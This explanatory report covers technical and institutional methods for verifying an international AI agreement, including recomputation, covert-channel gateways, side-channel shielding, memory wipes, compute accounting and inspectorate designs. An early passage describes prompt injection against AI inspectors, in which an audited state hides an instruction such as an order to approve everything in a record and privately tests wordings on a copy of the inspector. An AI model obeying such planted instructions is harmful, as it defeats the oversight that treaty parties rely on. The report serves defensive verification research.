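Suppose A's approved model writes 10,000 phishing emails and A records them all truthfully. Every rerun will match, because recomputation only shows that the declared model produced the declared text. Checking whether the workload breaks the rules is a separate task. If the rule is a list of approved models, B can easily compare hashes. For a rule against deception campaigns, someone has to read the text and judge whether it violates the rule.

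People can't read thousands of confidential records a day without learning A's secrets, so Cankaya suggests that AI models inside the auditing environment could do it. Cankaya mentions three early examples:

- Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's model Claude. It reads measurements such as power use, memory and temperature, and judges whether a chip was training or running a model.
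- Anthropic's Clio analyses what customers use Claude for and shows staff only general summaries. It has detected coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately did not connect it to automatic penalties.
- In a scheme called Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer therefore reveals at most two bits.

An inspector of this kind can be tricked by an instruction that A hides in a record, such as an order to approve everything that follows. Agentic Witnessing identifies this attack, called prompt injection, as a risk. If A had a copy of the inspector, it could test different wordings in private until one worked.

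Inspectors will also make mistakes. Suppose 3 of 3,000 sampled records are forbidden, and an inspector catches 90% of forbidden records but also flags 1% of innocent ones. The inspector will raise about 33 alarms, of which 30 will be false. Records are also harder to judge out of context. One email from a deception campaign may look like ordinary marketing, and the campaign might become obvious only when someone compares hundreds of related messages, which a random sample is unlikely to include together.

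In Cankaya's design, three computer systems must agree before a verdict can leave the auditing environment. If each system used a different AI inspector, they would often disagree on borderline cases. They would agree if they all used the same inspector with the same seed and exactly reproducible arithmetic, but then a trick that fooled one would fool all three. The parties might use different inspectors and investigate the inspectors' disagreements, but this would require many more investigations. Cankaya leaves open whether inspectors will become more reliable as fast as the models they inspect become more capable.

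### Why training is harder

Training, unlike running a model, requires the chips to work backwards after each pass to calculate how to adjust the weights. Some common software for this adds numbers in an unpredictable order, so Cankaya's results don't apply to training that uses it. Slower or more carefully written alternatives exist, and Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. However, thousands of chips also have to combine their results at every step, and B would have to reproduce the order of those additions.

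Each step also depends on the one before, so B has to start from a saved version of the model, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints can take many gigabytes each, even for a fairly small model, and A would have to keep them or be able to recreate them.

Arun and colleagues found an efficient way to settle a dispute when two companies have trained the same model and got different results:

1. Each company sends a referee hashes of its checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differ.
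2. The companies rerun the stretch of training before that point and send hashes of more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they have found the first step on which they disagree.
3. They send hashes for every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
4. The referee repeats that one operation, if necessary, and sees who was wrong.

With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the companies rerun less than 6% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. But the method works only if at least one of the two companies is honest. In a treaty, B or someone it trusted would have to repeat A's entire training run, with A's data and at A's scale, to get a result to compare with A's.

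B could instead rerun random steps from A's checkpoints. This works if A has falsified many steps, but A might need to falsify only one. A could train a forbidden model on undeclared chips and insert the weights between two ordinary steps of a declared run. If the run had 100,000 steps, 3,000 random checks would have a 3% chance of including the false step.

Such a jump should stand out because the weights would change by an unusual amount. An earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, uses this idea by rerunning the steps with the largest changes. Arun and colleagues point out that researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks on it. A zero-knowledge proof of every step would leave no step unchecked, but in 2024 it took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 125 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes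 a more efficient proof of training for language models.

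## Can hidden work or stolen secrets slip past the monitors?

Rerunning jobs can expose a false record, but not work that was never recorded. If A secretly trains a model on its 20,000 chips, it has to get the result to the people who want it without B's taps detecting it. B could also try to smuggle out A's secrets, because its equipment is in A's building and handles them. Both sides therefore have to deal with covert channels, which are ways of moving information past the monitoring equipment unnoticed.

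### A gateway that rewrites the traffic

B's network taps hash the contents of A's traffic, but every packet also has a header with addressing information, and A's software can freely choose some of the header's values. If A hid one bit in each of 1,000 connections a second, an accomplice outside could collect about 10 megabytes a day.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to remove these choices. It sits on the frontend link, just inside the point where A decrypts its customers' connections, and all traffic between the chips and the outside world must pass through it. A large site would probably use many of these devices, perhaps one for each group of chips.

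A component called an active warden overwrites the free values. It sets padding, the filler in short packets, to zero. It also gives each connection new identifying numbers and keeps a table of the old and new ones so replies still reach the right program. The table needs about 200 bytes per connection.

Some of the new numbers have to be random, because a hacker who could predict them might take over a connection. But if either state supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. The two sides therefore produce them together, by a method that cryptographers call a coin-flip protocol:

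1. A's device and B's device each pick a number and send the other a hash of it.
2. When both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the two agree and 1 where they differ. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100.

Neither device can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one of them generated its number at random. If the result is unfavorable to one side, its device could withhold its number, but the other side would notice. The devices prepare the numbers in advance so the traffic doesn't wait, and the warden has to use them in order. Both states watch the warden's output through passive splitters and can check that it used the right number each time.

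The gateway also has to hide when packets leave, because A could send a message by varying the gaps between them. It collects packets for, say, 10 milliseconds and then releases them on a fixed schedule. A could still vary how many packets leave in each period. On a link of 100 gigabits a second, up to 625,000 small packets fit into 10 milliseconds, so A could convey about 19 bits per period through the number alone, or 1,900 bits a second. A could convey far more through the order of packets from different customers. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore have the gateway send a fixed number of packets for each connection, in an order that the warden sets. A could then signal only by opening and closing connections. They expect this to carry much less but give no figure.

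The hashes going to B pass through the re-sending equipment described earlier, which does the same for their timing.

### What the gateway lets through

Even correct hashes can reveal A's secrets if each covers too little text. Chatbots often send answers one token at a time. If the tap hashed every packet separately, B could hash each of the model's roughly 200,000 possible tokens in advance and look up the matches. Hashing longer passages makes this harder. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to guess any sequence of three tokens, or about seven tokens of ordinary prose if only 1,000 are likely at each position. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing around 100 packets together.

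A, for its part, can pretend that its hardware has failed. Suppose a chatbot's answer breaks off in the middle. To B this looks like a fault, but A may have chosen the breaking point to convey a message. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, the choice conveys at most log₂ 8,000, or about 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues use the failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. If A faked failures at that rate, it could send

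96 × 13 ≈ 1,250 bits per day

or roughly 1 kbit. A's 20,000 chips could send about a tenth of that. B could search the records for suspiciously frequent failures, or the gateway could break off some answers at random to confuse the message, though customers would not like it. Much more could leave inside the model's answers, up to 40 Mbit/s from 200,000 chips, unless auditors can recompute them exactly.

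The gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but traffic from A's cluster could reach 80 gigabits a second, about 2,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden called NetWarden from a programmable network switch, and Cankaya and colleagues report that such devices can handle 100 gigabits a second. But NetWarden has a single owner who trusts it. For a treaty, Cankaya and colleagues would prefer a warden wired directly into an FPGA, which nobody has built. They expect that a small group of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, and specialists would then have to test it by attacking it.

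### Shielding, noise and filters

The design also assumes information can leave the building only through the gateway. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a May 2026 survey from MIRI, examines what it would take to make this true. Information can also leave as radio waves, as sound in air, metal or cooling water, as electrical signals on power cables, or through a hidden optical fibre, or someone can carry it out. Without defences, several of these routes could carry hundreds of thousands of bits a second or more.

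Blocking every leaked bit would be extremely expensive, so the survey proposes limiting leaks to a few kilobits a second. At 5 kbit/s, leaking a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years. The link would also be too slow for ordinary training across several groups of chips.

A standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, shows how to enforce a ceiling without knowing what tricks A might use:

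C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the most information a channel can carry per second, W is the range of frequencies available, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. B can lower C by weakening the signal or by adding noise. To hold a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1 kbit/s, B has to make the noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. Some commercial enclosures weaken radio signals far more than that, but AI racks need openings for air, water and cables. The survey therefore combines several cheaper defences:

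- Shielding. A sheet-metal box surrounds each group of eight racks. Air, pipes and cables enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, and more metal separates the racks.
- Noise. Transmitters inside the box broadcast noise that A can't predict. B's sensors can still hear A's signals, either by subtracting the noise, which B knows, or by listening when the transmitters briefly go silent.
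- Power filters. These stop fast signals on the cables. They have to let the ordinary supply through, and commercial filters usually let signals in the kilohertz range through as well, so B adds noise there too.
- Breaks in the path. Cooling water falls through the air in a transparent tank, which interrupts sound and electrical signals, and the racks stand on mounts that absorb vibration.
- Inspections. Inspectors look for hidden transmitters and sometimes take a randomly chosen rack apart.

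The survey estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. The power filters account for much of the uncertainty, because manufacturers now assemble them largely by hand. Guards and destroyed racks would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks at a time would use up tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

These figures come from three weeks of research. Nobody has built the combination, though engineers have demonstrated some of its parts, including noise subtraction in ordinary radios. The author is also unsure whether inspectors would find a transmitter that a state had hidden inside a component, even if they destroyed the component to look for it.

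The ceiling also has to apply to the whole site. Eight of the racks in the survey's example hold 576 chips, so A's cluster would need about 35 boxes. If A leaked a different part of the 70-billion-parameter model through each box at 5 kbit/s, the whole model would leave the site in about five weeks. B would need another barrier around the building, or a much lower limit for each box.

Sending text takes even less capacity than sending a model. At 17 bits per token, 5 kbit/s is enough for almost 300 tokens a second, or about 25 million a day. A limit that makes stealing a model impractical could therefore still let A collect the text produced by secret inference. *Suppressing Side Channels* describes such rates as borderline useless for hidden inference spread over several groups of chips, especially if B also makes A wipe the machines' memory regularly. But a job that fits inside one group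 needs the outside link only to receive its instructions and return its answer.

### Wiping the memory

The gateway can't stop a very small result from leaving, so B also wants to know whether the chips have spare capacity for secret work. One place to check is their memory, because a secret training run has to store its partly trained model somewhere.

Cankaya suggests memory challenges, in which a machine has to answer questions about the contents of its memory within a strict time limit. If A claims that a server holds a particular model, B can ask for a random piece of it. A server that had to fetch the piece from elsewhere would answer late. Ordinary working memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can reliably measure this difference. Most existing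 methods need a probe right next to the memory.

B can use the same idea to make A erase everything. If A has to fill the whole memory with random numbers that B can check, no room remains for a hidden model. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun to test this, and Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how it works:

1. B sends A's machine a short random starting number.
2. The machine calculates a long series of values and fills its memory with them. It computes each value by hashing the value's position together with several earlier values.
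3. B asks for the values at random positions. It can calculate the right answers itself without storing the whole series.

A might cheat by keeping its secret model in part of the memory and recalculating any missing value that B asked for. To prevent this, the calculation has to take longer than the time limit:

q < m

where q is the number of hashes A can compute before the deadline and m is the smallest number it needs to recreate a missing value. The processor that Amodo Design tested could compute 40.9 million hashes a second. With a deadline of one millisecond, q was 40,900, and the company set m at 65,536.

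This security requires a lot of extra calculation. In one arrangement, the machine had to compute about 2,000 times as many values as it stored, and filling 130 gigabytes would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into pieces, each with its own series, was much faster. Amodo Design estimates, from tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. A daily wipe would use about 3% of the chips' time, and a weekly one about 0.4%.

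The disks are a bigger problem because they take so long to fill. Filling a one-terabyte disk took more than an hour and a half, and the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours. The company is looking at wiping several disks in parallel and at data centres that keep the disks away from the chips. In that kind of data centre, B would have to monitor the disks separately and check whatever A loaded from them after a wipe.

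A also has to wipe all connected machines at the same time, or it could move the secret model from one to another. Some memory always remains unwiped because it holds the software that carries out the wipe. In a test on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the program overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes. Amodo Design hopes to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped on a large system. If A's cluster had four chips to a tray and every tray kept a gigabyte, the total would be five terabytes. Much of that would hold legitimate software, and B would have to check that none of it held parts of a secret model.

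For B, wiping is one of the least intrusive checks, because the machine's answers contain only random numbers and reveal nothing about A's work.

### Accounting for the chips' time

An empty memory does not show what the chips do between wipes. B could try to measure how busy they are by sending them puzzles, since a chip that is secretly working on something else will answer late. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI chips without relying on trusted hardware. One of its puzzles is to multiply large tables of numbers, an operation that accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in language models. B sends fresh random tables in each round, checks the answers, and compares the average response time with an agreed limit.

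Other work on the same chip caused measurable delays, but Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indications of use, not proof. The puzzles also consume electricity and computing time. A could have an undeclared chip of the same type solve them, so inspectors would still have to count the chips.

A less disruptive approach is to budget chip time, as described earlier. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of approach compute accounting. A doesn't have to explain every operation, but it has to show that the unexplained remainder is too small for a violation. Recomputation can help, because rerunning a job exactly also reveals how A ran it and therefore how much of the chips' capacity the job used. According to Cankaya, other researchers are working on ways to compare that usage with the whole cluster's capacity.

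The remainder is hard to measure from outside. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from an Nvidia A100 chip to calculate how much hidden work an electricity meter could miss. The energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the precision of the arithmetic and the numbers involved. Even when they assumed B knew the precision of the declared work, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two.

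A can exploit this by doing its declared work as efficiently as possible and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. If h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, the most hidden work that the meter can't rule out, as a multiple of the same capacity, is the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2 × (1 − h)

The first expression comes from the energy budget. It rises with h because more declared work gives A more energy to save. The second comes from the time left on the chip, which shrinks as h rises. It includes a factor of 2 because the chip can do hidden work twice as fast at lower precision. The two expressions are equal, at about 1.16, when h is 0.42. In the worst case, B's meter could therefore miss more work than the chip could do at its declared precision in the whole period.

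A might not reach this limit, because the limit assumes that every condition favors A at once. However, Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, which would equal the work of 8,200 chips in A's cluster. When they gave B more information and control, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the limit fell to 0.059, or about 1,200 chips. They took the readings from the chip's own energy counter, not an outside meter, and assumed that the declared work had taken place.

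The formula also shows that A can't hide anything on a chip that is fully busy with declared work. But B can't simply demand full use because, as Baker and colleagues note, an operator may have good reasons to run its chips below full speed, such as answering users faster.

### How small a leak matters

No set of defences will stop every bit from leaking, so A and B have to agree on how much leakage each can tolerate. The harm depends on what leaks. The table compares three of the limits discussed so far. The last is the budget for deliberate faults in the auditing environment, using the earlier example of 20 a year.

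| Limit on the leak | Time to send a 70-billion-parameter model | Time to send a 256-bit encryption key |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kbit/s through walls and cables | 3.5 years | 0.05 seconds |
| Faked failures on 200,000 chips, about 1.2 kbit a day | More than a million years | 5 hours |
| 20 deliberate faults a year, at one bit each | 28 billion years | 13 years |

None of these limits would stop a single yes-or-no answer, because the sender can choose when to leak it.

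This may be acceptable for the cluster. A already owns everything in it, so a leaked key or a single answer helps A only if a secret calculation produced something valuable. B can also use wipes and accounting to limit such calculations. Cankaya still says a team of attackers should test what A could achieve with a very slow link.

The auditing environment needs a much stricter limit on leaks, because B's computers work directly on A's secrets there. A single leaked bit could reveal whether a particular person had used A's model. A stolen key could be worth far more to B, especially in the scheme of Harack and colleagues, where A's encrypted records leave the country and the key could decrypt them. Because the auditing environment is small, A could afford the kind of shielded room that intelligence agencies use, which would be too slow and expensive to build around every cluster.

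Shielding doesn't prevent deliberate faults, and each of these may reveal more than one bit. If B's computer made 3,000 checks a day and B could see which one had failed, the choice of which check to spoil could convey about 11.5 bits (log₂ 3,000). Twenty faults on different days would convey about 230 bits, almost a complete key. A could reduce this by releasing a single combined verdict at a fixed time each day, so that B learned only that something had gone wrong. Investigators would still have to find out which check had failed without telling B.

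The parties can't reduce the budget to zero either, because equipment sometimes fails even when no one is cheating. At 3,000 checks a day, a limit of 20 faults a year allows no more than one fault in about 55,000 checks. Nobody has built an auditing environment of this kind, so nobody knows whether it could be that reliable.

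## How verification would work among several countries

The auditing environment in Cankaya's design already includes a third country, C, which supplies one of the three computers that check A's records. Cankaya does not discuss which country C should be or what it would be allowed to decide. C could settle disputes between A and B that might otherwise continue indefinitely, but its computer would also process A's secrets, and C might favour one side.

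### Three computers and two voting rules

Suppose the three computers examine the same sampled record from A's 20,000 chips, and each finds the job either permitted or forbidden. Cankaya requires unanimity: unless all three agree, no verdict leaves the room and an investigation begins. Under a majority rule, any two computers could decide. The choice matters most when somebody cheats:

| What happens in the room | Unanimity | Majority |
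|---|---|---|
| A's computer passes a job that is really forbidden | No verdict, investigation | B and C report the violation |
| B's computer falsely calls a job forbidden | No verdict, investigation | A and C clear the job |
| A and C collude to hide a violation | No verdict, investigation | They wrongly clear the job |
| B and C collude to invent a violation | No verdict, investigation | They wrongly accuse A |

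If the verdict must be unanimous, one honest computer can stop a false verdict, but A's computer can also block a true one. A majority rule removes this veto, so it makes violations more likely to be detected as long as C is honest. If C sides with A, B's computer finds the violation but is outvoted, and B never learns of the violation unless the room also releases the individual votes. Releasing them would let B's computer leak one bit each time it falsely dissents.

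Unanimity protects A's secrets better, because only the fact that there was a disagreement can leave without A's computer approving it. Under a majority rule, B and C could release anything that fits into a verdict. In Cankaya's design, a violation report could list the hashes of the suspicious records. If B and C falsely flagged ten of a day's 3,000 records, their choice of records could convey about 94 bits, more than a third of a 256-bit encryption key. Every verdict leaves through A's re-sending equipment, so A could hold it back, but A would then be suppressing an official verdict against itself, which B and C would call obstruction.

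The rules also handle honest errors differently. Suppose each computer gets one check in 1,000 wrong, independently of the others. Under unanimity, a single error blocks the verdict, so 3,000 checks a day would produce about

3,000 × (1 − 0.999³) ≈ 9

disagreements a day. A majority verdict is wrong only if two computers make an error on the same record, which would happen about once every 111 days.

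All of this assumes that C is independent. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. If C bought its computer from a manufacturer that B controlled, B might have two votes out of three. Adding states would make it harder to assemble a dishonest majority but, as with extra chip suppliers, would increase the risk of leaks.

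The parties could combine the rules by requiring all the computers to agree before anything leaves the room, while letting any two trigger further checks inside it. A could then not prevent an inquiry, and B and C could not publish A's secrets. A could still block the release of the result, so people would eventually have to take over from the computers.

### Bilateral checks or an international inspectorate

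The simplest arrangement is for states to inspect each other in pairs, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. When state B inspects state A, B keeps its own evidence and can respond immediately if A cheats. But n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten states would need 45 separate arrangements, each with inspectors travelling in both directions. Many countries lack the necessary specialists, and a third state, C, would have to rely on B's account of what it had found in A's data centres.

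An international inspectorate would send one team and report to every member. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although critics often dismiss the comparison. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, leaves that debate aside and examines 24 of the agency's tools individually. The IAEA uses three streams of information: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news reports and information from other governments. Its analysts compare the streams and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. Krawec credits this cross-checking for the system's success, and discusses three tools in detail:

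- A database of public information would be the easiest to copy. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent.
- Voluntary reporting is moderately feasible. Some states tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, or report more often. AI companies already publish safety information about new models and could add summaries of the computing power they used.
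- A complete inventory would be the hardest to introduce. Nuclear sites have to list all the nuclear material they hold. Data centres could submit confidential lists of their chips and other hardware, but only an authority with legal powers could compel them to do so.

Inventories work well for chips. If A's site started the year with 20,000 chips, received 1,500 and sent away 700, inspectors should find 20,800. If they count 20,740, A has to explain what happened to the other 60. To learn what the chips computed, the inspectorate would still need network taps, reruns or reports from the chips.

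The IAEA also has little experience of policing great powers. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian sites to open to the agency. When the agency's board finds a violation, it reports to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI inspectorate that relied on the Council could not force either of the two leading AI powers to comply.

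Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) instead propose a coalition led by those two powers. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. This would give the leading states more reason to take part, but smaller members could do little if the leaders excused each other's violations. Neither body looks likely for now. In November 2026 President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Krawec suggests starting with an international research initiative on verification, perhaps within the AI partnership of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. China is not an OECD member, so the partnership would be an awkward place for research that needs Chinese participation.

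### Shared control of the rules in the chips

States could also have the chips enforce the agreement. FlexHEG chips, which have a guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure, could refuse to run forbidden jobs, but states would have to decide who writes the rules. Aarne and Petrie describe a basic arrangement:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the public keys of a few "approvers" in each guarantee processor. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs.
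2. The approvers negotiate the rules, and each signs them with its private key. A chip installs the new rules only if it finds every signature.
3. The rules expire after a fixed time, such as three months. A chip with expired rules locks itself or falls back on a more restrictive basic set.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a majority of them can extend the old ones.

Because every approver has a veto, B cannot impose a rule that slows down A's chips. But new restrictions can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. The alternative is to require k votes out of n. A state can then block a rule alone if it has more than n − k votes. For example, if a rule needs seven votes out of ten, a state with four can block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand either a veto or enough votes to block a rule alone.

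Approvers could also abuse their power to extend the rules. With three approvers, any two could refuse an extension until the third makes concessions. If one signature were enough for an extension, C could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. The chips could report which rules they had installed, but C could claim that any that did not report were lost in transit. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting documents, though researchers would still have to work out the details.

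The signatures are worthless if someone at the factory installs the wrong keys. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest stationing a representative of each major bloc at every production site, assigning chips randomly to testing laboratories, and examining about one in 1,000 in detail. If an attacker had altered 1,000 chips, the chance of examining at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A single altered chip, which might be enough to steal a model, would go unexamined 99.9% of the time.

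Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement enforced by chips would probably be less stable than one based on verification alone. With verification, B can abandon its own restraint as soon as it catches A breaking the agreement. But if chips enforce the rules and A finds a way around them, the rules will still restrict B's chips, and A can refuse to sign any change that would lift them.

Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model of two blocs to estimate whether states would stay in an agreement. Suppose each bloc values winning an AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and breaking the agreement first gives it a 75% chance of winning. A 10% risk of catastrophe during the race could then keep both in the agreement. The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If a bloc valued it at three times the present balance, and defeat and catastrophe at zero, breaking the agreement would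 be worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 3, or about 2, compared with 1 for staying.

### Keys, software and samples

The three arrangements would probably divide the everyday powers as follows:

| Power | Bilateral checks | Inspectorate | Rules in the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding keys | Each state holds the keys to its own devices | The agency holds the keys to its monitors | Each approver holds a signing key |
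| Approving software | Host and rival both sign | The agency proposes, members approve | All approvers sign, or an agreed number |
| Choosing samples | Each state picks from the other's records | The agency's inspectors pick | Chips check jobs automatically, inspectors pick chips to examine |

Cankaya suggests that the small trusted computers could check that A and B have both signed an auditing program before running it. This would protect A from software written to steal its data, but it would also let A veto new tests, including better software for re-examining old records. The parties could instead let any two of the three states approve a program after A has had time to inspect it, but A would then have to accept some programs it distrusts.

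Choosing samples involves a similar conflict. If B can pick any record, it can target those that interest its spies, such as everything A's chips did during a military exercise. A, B and C could instead draw the samples jointly at random, using the gateway's coin-flip protocol. But B could not then choose to check the records that an informant's tip pointed to. The parties could draw most samples jointly and let each verifying state choose a few itself.

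### When a check fails

A failed check may mean that A cheated or that a machine broke, but the parties can agree beforehand how many failures to expect without cheating. Suppose a site like A's averages two unexplained failures a month in tests. If failures occur independently, there is a 32% chance of three or more in a month, but only about a 0.1% chance of eight or more. Eight failures could therefore trigger a formal inquiry. Even if nobody cheated, ten such sites would together trigger an inquiry about once every seven or eight years. In a typical month, A could also add five deliberate failures to the usual two without reaching the limit, so even isolated failures need some follow-up.

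Cankaya leaves open which disclosures should follow a failed check. For checking limits on AI research, MIRI favours automated reviews that involve people only when necessary. The human assessor in the scheme of Harack and colleagues could take over at that point. A complete procedure might look like this:

1. The three computers repeat the check, first on the same hardware and then on spares. This should expose random errors and broken processors.
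2. A gets one chance to correct the technical details it supplied, such as the software version.
3. The computers check other records from the same machine. Many failures close together suggest a defective machine or a series of false declarations.
4. The human assessor reads the disputed records.
5. Inspectors take the suspicious equipment to a laboratory.
6. Representatives of the states decide whether they have found an error, a violation or obstruction.

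Each step could reveal more about A, so B might deliberately cause failures to reach later steps. A might delay until it finished a secret project. The procedure would therefore need deadlines and a limit on how often B could demand the more intrusive steps. Any one state might be allowed to start the automated steps, while sending in a person might require two of three votes. A could block the final finding if it required unanimity.

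States can sometimes limit the damage without deciding who is to blame. Aarne and Petrie consider a government that claims to have lost some chips when it may have hidden them. If the chips need a regularly renewed licence to run, the licensing authority can refuse to renew it for the missing ones, and other states can verify that it has refused. Whether the government was telling the truth then matters much less, provided nobody has broken the chips' protection.

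Governments also need a way to discuss a failed check before they make public accusations. A channel like the one Washington and Beijing announced for AI incidents could carry early notice of the failure. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports one doubt about the American proposal for an alert system, that it does not involve private companies. These companies would hold many of the relevant records.

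### Measuring the same event

The United States and the Soviet Union reduced a similar technical dispute with an experiment. A treaty they signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the Americans suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. To measure an explosion, the Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and record how quickly the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred to use seismic waves.

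In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a bomb at its own test site while specialists from the other country measured it there. The first explosion was in Nevada in August, and the second was near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. Both sides could then compare the two methods on the same explosions. In 1990 they agreed on a verification protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty finally came into force.

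In an AI version, A could run a set of jobs on a small cluster, including planted faults and deliberate violations. B and C would monitor the cluster with their own equipment, and A would then reveal which jobs contained faults or violations. The states would swap roles and repeat the experiment. This would give them a shared estimate of the false alarm rate before they had to judge a real failure. It would not show that A would behave the same way on its main cluster, where it could use evasion methods it kept out of the experiment.

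Chinese and Western researchers have begun to plan for joint work of this kind. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, which organises international discussions on AI safety, published a paper by twelve of them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) first turns broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It then discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Of the designs described so far, inspections would probably count as oversight, zero-knowledge proofs as proof, and network taps or special chips as infrastructure.

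Shih and colleagues also recommend more research and testing, with government authorities and companies taking part, to develop verification methods that both countries trust. The paper does not commit either government to anything, but it shows that Chinese specialists are now helping to shape a field that Cankaya had described as having almost no research community in China.

Aarne and Petrie suggest practical rules for developing hardware jointly. Each side would have to justify every design choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Some people suspect, for example, that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Each bloc could also build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be as strong as possible.

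### American chips in the Gulf

Hosting in a third country adds another government whose cooperation the verifier needs. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are paying for large data centres that use American chips. G42 is an AI company aligned with the UAE government, and HUMAIN belongs to Saudi Arabia's state investment fund. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, compared four projects using information public by October 2025.

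| Project | Who controls the building | Who runs the AI systems | Safeguards made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | G42 | Microsoft | A binding contract and export licence conditions |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | American companies, as planned | A government framework with unsettled details |
| Amazon and HUMAIN | Not public | Amazon runs the cloud, HUMAIN the models | Export controls, Saudi oversight and company rules |
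| Nvidia and HUMAIN | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | No special agreement |

The Microsoft contract goes furthest. Its text is secret, but Microsoft has said that G42 must check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese customers. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every three months, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft also considered putting the chips and model weights in a separately secured area, a "vault within a vault".

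Washington was also negotiating a broader deal that could give the UAE up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42. Chavez expected the licences to require activity logs, audits and American inspection rights, and to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel.

Washington's limits on remote access to chips and Nvidia's tracking requirement, both from November 2026, add to these controls, but someone still has to carry out the inspections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the American think tank IAPS, finds that the US export control agency was struggling with a small budget and outdated technology in July 2026. IAPS therefore prefers methods that involve private companies. This would provide more inspectors, but a company that checks its own customers has a commercial reason not to find violations.

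None of these measures removes the host's physical control. The UAE could keep Microsoft's staff out of G42's building, cut off the power, refuse visas to inspectors or force local employees to help it tamper with the chips. Encryption might still protect the model weights, but arbitrators in London could not recover the building. The main deterrent is that Washington could stop future chip deliveries. That threat is strongest while the host has few chips and expects many more.

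The Gulf terms are also meant to keep American chips out of Chinese hands, while a treaty would have to show China that American companies are obeying limits on AI. If China were the verifier, it would want to install its own network taps and auditing computer, but a ban on Chinese technology and personnel would keep out its equipment and inspectors. Washington would have to change the licences, and the treaty would need separate obligations for the American operator and the host government. The UAE would also be a questionable choice for the third state in the auditing environment because it depends on the United States for chips.

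### What other countries would gain

Most countries have neither advanced chip factories nor leading AI laboratories. They could still suffer from an accident or attack that began in another country, so they would benefit from an agreement that made such events less likely. They might also get better information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that an internationally accepted way to check developers' claims could become a shared source of knowledge about AI. It could also help countries share the technology and distribute its benefits more fairly.

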